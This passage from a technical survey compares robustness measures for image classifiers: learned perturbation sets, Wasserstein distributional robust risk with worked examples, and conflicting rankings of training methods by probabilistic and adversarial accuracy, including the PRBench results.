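where J is the matrix of derivatives of G with respect to δ. Equal volumes of parameters therefore give equal areas of images only if this factor is constant. For a neural network that generates images, nothing makes it constant, so "uniform over the parameters" has no special claim to be the natural distribution.

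*PRoA* (2022) bounds the failure probability under "functional perturbations", its term for changes such as rotation and translation. According to Zhao, the method draws plain random samples and applies an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality. The ordinary version states that, with k failures in n draws and 95% confidence,

$$p\ \le\ \frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

This holds only if the tester fixes n in advance. Someone who checks after every draw and stops at the first favorable result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. The adaptive version uses a somewhat wider margin that is valid for all n simultaneously, so the tester can stop as soon as the bound shows whether the image passes. This saves draws on clear cases. In the rotation example at ρ = 0.05, a test with the ordinary margin would typically take about 110 draws to fail the image under uniform sampling and about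 920 to pass it under the Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 degrees.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more draws than necessary when failures are rare, because it does not account for the low variance of the count when p is small. Showing that p is below 1% with no failures observed takes 14,979 draws with Hoeffding's inequality and 299 with the exact binomial limit. *PRoA* compares its estimates with the Agresti–Coull interval, an approximate method that adds about two successes and two failures to the counts and then uses a normal approximation. None of these methods needs access to the network's parameters, and the number of draws does not depend on how many parameters G has.

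### Learning a neighborhood from pairs of images

Nobody has a formula for adding frost to a photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn G from pairs of images, where the second image in each pair is a perturbed version of the first. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks trained together:

- The encoder receives both images and outputs a normal distribution over latent codes, lists of numbers that describe the change.
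- The prior network receives only the original image and outputs a normal distribution over the codes that are plausible for it.
- The decoder receives the original image and a code and produces a perturbed image.

Training rewards the decoder for reproducing the real perturbed image and penalizes the encoder's distribution for departing from the prior. Without that penalty, the codes for real changes could end up anywhere, so a code drawn at random from the prior might not represent a real change.

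The learned neighborhood is a ball of codes. If μ(x) and σ(x) are the prior's mean and standard deviations, and g is the decoder, it is

$$S(x)=\big\{\,g(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u,\;x)\ :\ \|u\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\big\}$$

Wong and Kolter compute the encoder's average code for every pair in a validation set and set ε to the largest distance from the center. They err on the large side because too small a neighborhood would leave out changes an attacker could use.

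They then test the set on pairs the networks have not seen. First, they search the ball for the image closest to the real perturbed one. A small remaining error means the set contains a good approximation of the real change. Second, they draw random codes and average the error, which shows whether typical samples resemble real changes.

| Perturbation | Error of the best match | Average error of random draws | Ratio |
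|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, scaling and shifts of MNIST digits | 0.11 | 0.54 | 20% |
| Blur, weather and digital corruptions of CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 17% |
| Real lighting changes in photographed scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 | 12% |
| Pixel noise of radius 0.3 on MNIST | 0.25 | 0.32 | 78% |

The ratio is easier to interpret than the errors, which depend on how the images are scaled. For structured changes, the best match is five to eight times as close as a random draw. For pixel noise, the best match is barely closer than a random draw because noise has no structure to encode.

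Wong and Kolter also prove that a well-trained autoencoder passes both tests. Their bounds are tightest when reconstruction is perfect and the encoder's distribution equals the prior. But the code would then contain no information about the perturbed image, so reconstruction could be perfect only if the original image completely determined the change. The theorems justify the training objective, but measured errors are better evidence about any particular generator.

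### The gap inside a learned neighborhood

The CIFAR-10 generator was trained on 12 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. The next table gives the accuracy of several classifiers on the real corruptions and under PGD attacks on the latent code. The three attack radii are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the distances at which the encoder places real corruptions.

| Training data | Real corruptions | Attack, ε = 2.7 | Attack, ε = 3.9 | Attack, ε = 10.2 |
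|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 67.0% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Real corruptions | 87.7% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random draws from the learned set | 90.5% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Attacks within the learned set | 90.3% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The gap here is much larger than in the spatial test. A classifier trained on the real corruptions classifies 87.7% of them correctly, but only 17.8% of images are still classified correctly under an attack of radius 10.2. The main reason is probably that the generator's code has about 500 numbers, since the gap is small only when the code is short. A random code drawn from the prior moves about one standard deviation along any given direction, whereas an attack that uses the ball's full radius can move 28. For a linear score, the ratio of worst-case to random shift is therefore 28, compared with 96 for pixel noise and 1.7 for a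 single angle.

A long code also makes the radius hard to interpret. Half of the real corruptions have codes within 3.9 of the center, but a random draw from the prior typically lies about 22 away. Many of the 500 coordinates probably have little effect on the image, so the encoder can leave them near the center for a real corruption, while a random draw varies all of them. Sampling uniformly from the ball of radius 3.9 would not help, because each coordinate would move by only about 0.17 and nearly every draw would look like the image at the center.

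Reducing the radius removes whole types of corruption as well as severe cases. At radius 5, the ball contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost, snow, glass blur and elastic distortion, so a robustness score at that radius would give no information about the excluded types.

Compared with training on random draws from the learned set, attack-based training raised accuracy at radius 10.2 from 43.4% to 55.6% but made no difference on real corruptions. On three further types of corruption that neither the generator nor the classifiers had seen, the two methods reached 89.9% and 89.6%. Random draws were therefore just as effective for ordinary operation.

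### Learning from unpaired images

Paired images, such as photographs of the same street sign in sunshine and in snow, are often unavailable. Robey, Hassani and Pappas's method requires only two separate collections, such as sunny signs and snowy signs. They use MUNIT, an existing image-translation system that separates what an image shows from the conditions in which it appears. A short code represents the conditions, with two numbers for small images such as house-number digits and eight for larger ones. Varying the code produces different amounts of snow on the same sign.

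They propose three ways to train a classifier with such a generator:

- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) adds several randomly transformed copies of each image.
- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws several random transformations and keeps the ones with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) follows the gradient of the loss to a damaging code, as PGD does with pixels.

The table shows accuracy on test images from the second collection after training on labeled images from the first. GTSRB and CURE-TSR are collections of traffic-sign images.

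| Change | Standard | PGD on pixels | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, brightness | 30.5% | 36.2% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| SVHN, contrast | 55.9% | 57.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
| GTSRB, brightness | 40.3% | 34.7% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| GTSRB, contrast | 44.5% | 41.9% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 53.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2% | 50.9% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
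| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6% | 62.3% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

Adversarial training on pixels gave little or no protection against any of these changes. Robey, Hassani and Pappas conclude that the sampling methods generally do better than the gradient method against almost all sources of variation. This overstates the table's results a bit, since the gradient method is best in three of seven rows. All the scores are averages over images from the second collection, so they don't show which method gives the best worst-case accuracy.

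MRT may be less adversarial than the text suggests, because the text describes a choice for each image but the published algorithm compares the total loss of a batch. If losses are normally distributed, the best of ten draws for a single image is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, but choosing once for a batch of 64 raises the average loss per image by only about 0.2 standard deviations. This would explain why MRT and MDA are never more than 2.5 points apart.

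### Missing variations and changed labels

The quality of the generator limits both training and measurement. Robey, Hassani and Pappas trained a generator to change the contrast of SVHN images, saved it at eight stages of its training, and used each version to train classifiers. The version saved after 10 steps produced random noise, and the resulting classifiers were no better than ordinary ones. Classifier accuracy rose as the generator improved. Robey and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that a learned generator reflects real conditions.

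Suppose a generator misses a share m of the variations that occur in operation. If p is the failure probability on the variations it covers, the true failure probability can be anywhere from (1 − m)p to (1 − m)p + m. With p = 0.5% and m = 2%, it could be as high as 2.5%, so the measurement cannot support a claim at ρ = 1%. More random draws do not help, because they come from the same generator. The best-match test can reveal such gaps, but an average error can stay low even if the generator reproduces a few changes very badly.

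A generative model may well miss severe conditions. In one experiment, Robey, Hassani and Pappas trained a generator on images of signs with no snow and with light snow (level 2 of 5). Classifiers trained with it reached 88.0% accuracy at level 3 but 70.7% at level 5. Standard training on labeled images with no snow and light snow reached only 60.9% at level 5. A test limited to light snow would not have shown the drop between levels 3 and 5.

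The opposite error is a generated image that no longer shows the labeled object. If this happens for a share s of codes, even a perfect classifier has a measured failure probability of s. At s = 0.1%, the image still passes at a tolerance of ρ = 1%, which allows for rare generator mistakes. Its adversarial accuracy is zero, however, because a worst-case search looks for those mistakes.

The autoencoder's training objective does not rule out such mistakes. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error function with a spike of height a and a width of 2/a². As a grows, the average error shrinks toward zero while the maximum grows without limit. They looked at images from their attacks and found that these still resembled reasonable corruptions, but they checked only a few examples.

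Hand-written transformations can have the same problem. Robey, Hassani and Pappas describe a rotation model that allows a full turn, so it can make a 6 look like a 9. Another of their examples recolors the black background of MNIST digits with any red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. The digits are white, so on a white background little is visible except the gray edges of the strokes. About 0.1% of the possible background colors are within 25 steps of white in all three values. A tester with ρ = 1% can ignore them, but a worst-case tester has to exclude them by hand.

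## How does Wasserstein robust risk connect average and worst-case loss?

The measures so far score each input separately and then average the scores. Wasserstein robust risk instead lets an adversary change the whole data distribution. It is the highest expected loss over all distributions within a given transport distance of the original, so the adversary can leave some images alone and change others a lot.

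### Transport distance and the robust risk

A data distribution resembles piles of sand, one for each image, whose sizes are the images' probabilities. Turning one distribution P into another, Q, means carrying sand to new places. A transport plan π specifies how much sand goes from each starting point x to each destination x′, and c(x, x′) is the cost of moving one unit. The transport distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

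$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[c(x,x')\big]$$

Suppose two equally likely inputs lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and the new distribution puts them at 0.2 and 1.4. If we measure each move by its length, the plan with the smallest average move shifts one input by 0.2 and the other by 0.4, so the transport distance is 0.3. Sending each input to the other destination would give an average of 1.1. For classifiers, changing a label counts as an infinite distance, so only the images move.

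With a budget B, the robust risk is

$$R(B)=\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le B}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

This definition requires only a transport cost and a budget, not a sampling distribution. Its adversary can move an image to a region where the original distribution has no probability, whereas the adversary in CVaR can only reweight perturbations that the sampling distribution already produces.

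### A price on movement

Nobody can search through all distributions directly. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, a 2016 paper by Blanchet and Murthy, supplied the standard way around this, a duality theorem that reduces the search to a single number λ:

$$R(B)=\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda B+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(h(x'),y)-\lambda\,c(x,x')\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

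The number λ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. For each input, the adversary looks for the destination that maximizes the loss minus λ times the transport cost. It is easy to show that every λ gives a valid upper bound. The expected loss under any allowed distribution equals the expected value of this penalized loss plus λ times the expected transport cost. The first term is at most the expectation in the formula, and the second is at most λB. Proving that the best λ makes the bound exact is harder. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) describes such dual formulas as a main appeal of transport-based sets and extends the theorem to several budgets at once.

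When λ is very large, the penalty for moving an input outweighs almost any increase in loss, so the expectation in the formula approaches the clean average loss. If the penalty is λ times the distance moved and the loss never rises by more than L per unit of distance, the expectation equals the clean average loss once λ reaches L. When λ is near zero, movement is barely penalized, and the expectation approaches the highest loss anywhere in the input space.

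So the lower endpoint is clean loss, not the random-noise loss that q-norms and CVaR reach at their lenient ends.

### Ten inputs and three adversaries

The Wasserstein distance of order k averages the k-th power of the distance moved, then takes the k-th root. Limiting it to ε therefore keeps the average of distanceᵏ at or below εᵏ. As k goes to infinity, the limit applies to the longest single move instead of an average. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that the infinite order reproduces the usual adversary, who can move every input by up to ε. They call the threat at finite orders strictly stronger than this adversary, a result they credit to Staib and Jegelka.

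For example, a classifier correctly labels ten equally likely inputs that lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0 from the decision boundary. An input that reaches the boundary counts as an error, and the budget is ε = 0.3.

- The per-input adversary (order infinity) can move each input by 0.3, which flips the three nearest inputs.
- The first-order adversary has a total of 10 × 0.3 = 3 units of distance to spend. Flipping the seven nearest inputs takes 2.8. The remaining 0.2 pays for a quarter of the move of 0.8 that the eighth input needs, so the total is 7.25.
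- The second-order adversary has 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 units of squared distance. Flipping the five nearest inputs takes 0.55, and the remaining 0.35 nearly covers the 0.36 for the sixth, so the total is about 5.97.

Each input represents a tenth of the distribution, so the adversary can flip a quarter of an input by moving a quarter of that probability and leaving the rest in place. With the 0-1 loss, the adversary first flips the inputs that need to move the least to be misclassified, and flips only part of the last one. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this allocation rule to Ho-Nguyen and Wright, who showed that it is a fractional knapsack problem.

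The dual formula gives the same answer. For the first-order adversary, an input at distance d contributes 1 − λd if that is positive and zero otherwise.

| Price λ | λ times the budget | Average loss after paying for moves | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The lowest bound is 0.725, or 7.25 inputs out of ten. It occurs at λ = 1.25, where the penalty for moving the eighth input is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, equal to the loss added by the error.

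Wasserstein risk of any finite order is at least as high as the risk under a per-input adversary with the same budget. If no input moves farther than ε, the average move is also at most ε, so the finite-order adversary can use every attack available to the per-input one. Lowering the order therefore makes the test harsher, while a smaller budget or a larger penalty on moving inputs brings the risk back toward clean loss.

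| Budget ε | Inputs flipped, order ∞ | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 5.97 | 7.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8.6 | 9.5 |

If the transport cost is infinite beyond a fixed distance, Wasserstein robust risk runs from clean loss at zero budget to ordinary adversarial risk at that radius as the budget grows. In the example, with each move capped at 0.3, a first-order budget of zero flips no inputs, 0.01 flips one, 0.03 flips two and 0.06 flips three. Larger budgets have no further effect because the result already matches that of a per-input adversary with the same cap.

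### The penalized form and its certificate

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the idea usable for neural networks by giving up control of the budget. They fix the price λ in advance and train the network to minimize the average penalized loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(h(x'),y)-\lambda\,c(x,x')\big)\Big]$$

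The algorithm perturbs each training image by gradient ascent on the loss minus the penalty, using 15 steps in the experiments, and then updates the parameters on the perturbed image. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as standard training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

The penalty can make the search much easier than in an ordinary attack. A network's loss usually has many peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. But suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the transport cost curves upward at least as fast as half the squared distance. If λ exceeds L, subtracting the penalty from the loss leaves a function with a single peak, which gradient ascent can find reliably.

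The one-dimensional loss x²/2, for which L = 1, shows what happens as λ falls to L. Suppose the input starts at x = 1, where the loss is 0.5, and the cost is half the squared distance. At λ = 11, the best destination is 1.1 and the penalized loss is 0.55. At λ = 2, the destination is 2 and the penalized loss is 1. At λ = 1, there is no best destination, because moving farther always increases the loss more than the penalty.

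The condition excludes networks built from ReLUs, the common units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so no finite L exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard, and they instead use exponential linear units, whose slope has no jump.

Their certificate comes from the easy half of the duality theorem. With high probability, for every price λ and budget B at once,

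$$R(B)\ \le\ \lambda B+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(h(x'),y_i)-\lambda\,c(x_i,x')\big)+\text{sampling error}$$

where n is the number of training examples. The bound is tightest when B equals the average cost of the moves that the adversary actually makes at price λ. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n but grows with the complexity of the network, and Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses. Their plots of the certificate leave it out. For a fixed set of test images the sampling error disappears, and the bound then covers both shifts of that set and ordinary per-input attacks of the same size.

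The certificate limits the error rate only indirectly, through the loss. Cross-entropy is at least 0.69 for any wrong answer, so a certified loss of 0.1 guarantees an error rate of at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, under every allowed shift. Sinha and colleagues measure movement in squared distance, so a budget of 0.01 corresponds to a root-mean-square movement of 0.1.

On MNIST, all the methods compared had at least 99% clean accuracy. The Wasserstein-trained network resisted small PGD perturbations better than networks from standard training and three kinds of adversarial training, but it did worse against larger perturbations than networks trained by other methods. This fits the theory, since a larger perturbation budget means a lower penalty on perturbations, and when the penalty is below L, gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the maximum. Even at the penalty used for training, the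 single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, gradient ascent could stop too early and make the computed bound too low.

Fixing λ also means that the trainer doesn't choose the budget directly. Any given λ is right for some budget, but Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that it may be far from the best λ for the budget someone wants. The penalized form has nevertheless remained common in practice, according to *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026). That paper trains a second network to compute where the adversary moves each input, and builds it so that swapping destinations among the inputs could never reduce the total transport cost.

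### A first-order approximation

The 2023 paper by Bai and colleagues avoids the search for λ by asking how fast the robust risk rises when the budget is small. Let g(x) be the steepest rate at which the loss at x can rise per unit of distance. For orders above 1 and a loss with bounded slope,

$$R_k(\varepsilon)\approx R(0)+\varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}[g(x)^q]\big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1k+\frac1q=1$$

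R_k(ε) is the robust risk at order k and budget ε, and the error of the approximation shrinks faster than ε. The second term contains a q-norm, which here averages slopes over the data instead of losses over perturbations. When k is infinite, q is 1 and the norm is the mean slope. When k is 2, the norm is the root mean square slope, and as k falls toward 1, it approaches the steepest slope in the dataset.

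Suppose the slope is 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half. The per-input adversary moves every input by ε and raises the average loss by 2ε. The second-order adversary moves each input in proportion to its slope, by 0.45ε and 1.34ε, and raises the average loss by 2.24ε. If all slopes were equal, both adversaries would raise the average loss by the same amount.

Bai and colleagues turn this rule into an attack that resembles PGD. Each step moves an image farther if the loss is steeper there, and a projection then scales all the moves down if together they exceed the dataset's budget. The choice of loss is crucial because cross-entropy is often steepest on images that the network already misclassifies, so the attack wastes its budget on them. They therefore replace cross-entropy with a loss that is flat for misclassified images.

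They attacked networks from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained networks, on CIFAR-10. The table gives average accuracy.

| Attack | Pixel changes, ε = 8/255 | Euclidean length, ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Per input, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Order 2, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Order 2, replacement loss | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The true accuracy at order 2 cannot exceed the true accuracy against the per-input adversary. With cross-entropy and pixel changes, however, the measured accuracy was 61.32% at order 2 and 57.66% against the per-input adversary, so the order-2 attack missed many errors. The replacement loss removed the contradiction, but the lower accuracies it gave are still only upper bounds on the true accuracy.

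The gap in accuracy between the two adversaries varies widely across networks. One large network in the collection had 66.58% accuracy against the per-input adversary and 47.97% against the order-2 adversary, while a smaller one had 58.63% and 51.17%. A network can score well against the per-input adversary even if many images are misclassified under perturbations just outside the radius. The order-2 adversary can reach those perturbations by using less of its budget on easier images.

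The same approximation gives a quick estimate of how much accuracy a network keeps. If the average loss is 0.5 on all images and 2 on the misclassified ones, and a shift raises the overall average to 0.8, the network should keep at least (2 − 0.8)/(2 − 0.5) = 80% of its clean accuracy. For a batch of 100 images on one common architecture, the calculation took about half a second, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack. But the theorem holds only in the limit of small budgets and assumes that attacks rarely succeed. At a budget of 8/255, some of the estimated lower bounds were higher than the accuracy measured with AutoAttack. Those bounds were wrong, because AutoAttack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

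### Stronger attacks and training

Later attacks showed how far the 2023 figures were from the worst case. Le and colleagues first searched for errors near each image, then solved the allocation problem from the ten-input example, allowing probability to be split. They tested this method at a budget of 8/255 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 84.59% clean accuracy.

| Adversary | Lowest accuracy found |
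|---|---|
| Per input | 55.54% |
| Order 2, attack of Bai and colleagues | 46.71% |
| Order 2, same attack with refined points and better allocation | 31.42% |
| Order 2, search and allocation of Le and colleagues | 25.19% |
| Order 1, search and allocation of Le and colleagues | 12.89% |

The results fall in the same order as for the ten inputs, and their search gave the lowest second-order accuracy on all 18 networks they tested. Since Bai and colleagues' attack overestimated accuracy by more than 20 points on this network, the 45.46% average above is probably also much too high.

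Le and colleagues also show that the choice of loss can reverse a comparison between classifiers. Suppose there are ten classes, and one classifier gives the correct class barely more than a tenth of the probability on every input. It is always right, but its cross-entropy is close to 2.3. A second classifier always gives slightly more than half the probability to a wrong class and the rest to the correct class. It is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is near 0.7. Because each classifier's loss is the same on every input, no shift changes it, and the second classifier has the lower robust risk at every budget. Le and colleagues prove that only the 0-1 loss, up to rescaling and a constant for each label, ranks classifiers by robust accuracy in every case.

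Bai and colleagues (2025) took five networks that already resisted per-input attacks and trained them against second-order attacks for up to 20 more epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy under second-order attacks rose for all five, by between 1 and 10 percentage points. The largest gain was from 43.76% to 53.42%, and that network's accuracy under per-input attacks also rose, from 60.14% to 62.12%. The three networks that had originally trained on extra data lost 1.4 to 3.1 points of per-input accuracy, possibly because the additional training used only the original images. All of these scores come from the same kind of attack that the networks trained against, so stronger attacks might reduce the gains.

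### Does an average budget describe anything real?

One objection is that no physical source of noise has an average budget. Sensor noise doesn't depend on how far an image lies from the decision boundary, so it won't be weaker on images that are hard to flip and stronger on the others. A tester who wants to know how often camera noise causes errors would learn little from a figure like 12.89%.

Defenders of the measure also want it to cover uncertainty about the data. Sinha and colleagues list changes in the data-generating distribution alongside deliberate attacks. Bai and colleagues refer to Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without known odds, in this case about how well a dataset describes reality. If a hospital starts to admit different patients, some of its scans may change little while others change a great deal. A budget on the average change allows for that, unlike a fixed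 limit on every image.

This is a good argument for considering whole distributions, but a weaker one for the budgets these experiments use. Raising every pixel value by a tenth of the full range is an ordinary change in lighting, but it moves each image by more than three times the budget of 8/255, so it lies outside the allowed set at every order. The set also includes shifts that no classifier should have to handle correctly. No image can move by more than the full pixel range, so a first-order adversary with this budget can replace 3.1% of the images with any others. It could replace photographs of cats with trucks and keep the label "cat", and a perfect classifier would then lose 3.1 points of accuracy. At order 2, the adversary can replace only 0.1% of the images this way.

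A small budget also does not cover the difference between a training set and the distribution it came from. The guarantee that Bai and colleagues use for unseen data relies on a bound on that difference, and the bound shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of images and d is the number of input values. With 3,072 input values, halving the bound would take 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, times as many images. Bai and colleagues mention other results that avoid this dependence on dimension under stronger assumptions.

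A better transport cost would answer part of the objection. If it measured changes in lighting or camera angle instead of pixel values, a small budget could include realistic shifts and exclude the trucks. The robust risk would still be the loss under the most damaging shift within the budget, and an actual change of hospital or camera is not especially likely to produce that shift.

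## How do trained classifiers rank under the different measures?

Two sets of experiments rank training methods by ProbAcc and seem to reach opposite conclusions. In 2022, Robey and colleagues found that a network trained to minimize CVaR, the average loss over the worst sampled perturbations, beat every adversarially trained network. In PRBench (November 2025), Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training beats CVaR training. Much of the disagreement arises because the two count different test images.

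### The 2022 results

Robey and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with ten methods and tested them at radius 8/255. The table shows six of the methods. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's predictions for the original and the attacked image, and DALE is an adversarial training method from Robey's earlier work.

| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD attack | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
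|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 84.20% | 79.17% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 86.35% | 84.15% | 79.19% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 90.63% | 88.55% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.90% | 82.32% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 84.69% | 50.02% | 83.77% | 83.53% | 82.90% |
| TRADES | 80.42% | 80.25% | 48.54% | 79.38% | 79.12% | 78.65% |

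CVaR training has the highest ProbAcc at every tolerance and loses only half a point of clean accuracy. At ρ = 0.01 it leads DALE by 5.65 points, although Robey and colleagues report a lead of more than six points over all other methods. Their claim that the lead grows as the tolerance gets stricter holds against standard training, where it rises from 5.1 to 9.4 points, but not against PGD training, where it falls from 8.3 to 6.2. Standard training ranks above PGD training at ρ = 0.05 but below it at ρ = 0.01.

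For the CVaR-trained network, 88.55% of test images pass the random test at ρ = 0.01, but only 0.71% withstand the PGD attack. At least 87.8% of images therefore pass the random test and still have an error that PGD can find. The same is true of at least 35% of images for the PGD-trained network.

The networks that Robey and colleagues trained on the q-norm and the tilted loss had a lower ProbAcc(0.01) than the standard network, at 74.76% and 76.46% respectively. On MNIST, where the radius was 0.3, CVaR training produced a ProbAcc(0.01) only 0.2 points higher than PGD training did (98.54% versus 98.34%), but its adversarial accuracy was 68 points lower (26.03% versus 94.45%).

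### PRBench

PRBench covers 229 networks across seven datasets and ten architectures, and has a public leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues compare standard training, six kinds of adversarial training, training on three shapes of random noise, CVaR training and a hybrid called AT-PR. They draw 100 perturbations per image, as Robey and colleagues did, and also run several attacks, including AutoAttack.

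Ordinary adversarial training targets the tallest peak in the loss, while AT-PR, as Zhao describes the goal, targets the widest one. In PRBench, AT-PR runs PGD to find five candidate errors for each image, explores the decision boundary around them, and trains on the candidate surrounded by the largest region in which every perturbation causes an error. Removing a wide region of errors should reduce the local failure probability more than removing a narrow one.

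Zhang and colleagues also add their own variant, KL-PGD. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's predicted probabilities, then trains the network on the perturbed input with the usual cross-entropy loss.

The next table gives their results for ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. The ProbAcc column uses radius 0.03.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | ProbAcc(0.01) | Seconds per epoch |
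|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 94.90% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 98.22% | 25 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 98.14% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 160 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", but that training for probabilistic robustness does not do the same for adversarial robustness. They cautiously suggest that separate methods for improving probabilistic robustness may be largely unnecessary in practice. The drawbacks they list for adversarial training include lower clean accuracy and a larger gap between accuracy on training and test images. For PGD training, this gap was 25 points under attack and 11 points under noise, while the noise-trained network had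 a gap of about 5 points under noise.

The proposed explanation for the larger gap relies on bounds that contain an extra term for adversarial training. These bounds assume that the network's slopes change gradually, which is not true of networks built from ReLUs, such as ResNet-18. Upper bounds also can't establish which method has the larger gap, so the measurements are better evidence.

### Which images count

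PRBench computes ProbAcc only on the images that a network classifies correctly without noise. It computes adversarial accuracy on all test images, and Robey and colleagues compute their ProbAcc on all test images too. The difference matters because the adversarially trained networks misclassify many more clean images.

Multiplying PRBench's ProbAcc by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly without noise and that also pass the noise test. Images misclassified without noise all count as failures, as in the modified score that Bungert and colleagues proposed. The original definition can give a slightly higher number because a few of these images still pass the noise test. Dividing the 2022 scores by clean accuracy approximately converts them to ProbAcc.

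| Training | 2022, all images (published) | PRBench, all images (calculated) | 2022, correct images only (calculated) | PRBench, correct images only (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.2% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 89.8% |
| Random noise | 79.2% | 89.4% | 84.1% | 94.9% |
| CVaR | 88.6% | 83.2% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| PGD | 82.3% | 82.2% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| TRADES | 78.7% | 81.9% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

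When the measure includes all images, adversarial training loses its lead in PRBench. Uniform noise ranks first, and PGD training falls below standard training. AT-PR drops to 84.8% and KL-PGD to 85.9%, which puts KL-PGD second. When the measure includes only correctly classified images, PGD and TRADES beat CVaR training in the 2022 experiment too. Each experiment can therefore support either conclusion about adversarial training, depending on which images are counted.

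Zhang and colleagues present the 2022 denominator as a possible inconsistency in the evaluation code, which they corrected. They argue that a network shouldn't get credit for being "robustly wrong", meaning that it gives the same wrong answer with and without noise. But the 2022 code, as they describe it, matches the formula in the 2022 paper, which compares each answer with the true label, so an image that the network always gets wrong already counts as a failure. The objection would apply to a score that compares the network's answers under noise with its answer on the clean image.

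They also cite another paper's view that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero. That view favors the 2022 convention, because an image scored zero stays in the average, whereas PRBench removes misclassified images.

Removing misclassified images can still be justified because it separates the damage done by noise from the errors a network makes anyway. This helps someone who has already accepted a network's clean accuracy and wants to know how much noise will lower it. PRBench also prints clean accuracy next to the robustness scores, so readers can multiply the two themselves.

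This convention has a serious flaw for choosing between networks, however, because each network is tested on a different set of images. Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and 85 of those 95 pass the noise test, for a score of 89.5%. If it misclassified the other ten even without noise, its score would rise to 100%, though it would be a worse network.

Something like this could explain PRBench's result. The standard network classifies 9.7% of test images correctly without noise but fails the noise test on them. The PGD-trained network misclassifies at least 11% of images that the standard network gets right. If the first group lies inside the second, the standard network passes the noise test on every image that both networks classify correctly. Scoring the two networks on the images they both get right would show whether this explanation is correct.

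Adversarial training therefore produces a network that noise rarely disturbs "for free" only if the training is already needed for protection against attacks. For someone who needs only protection from noise of this size, choosing PGD over noise training would lower clean accuracy by about ten points and make each epoch take ten times as long.

The same calculation for ResNet-18 on six datasets gives similar results. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs, and the last two datasets are subsets of ImageNet.

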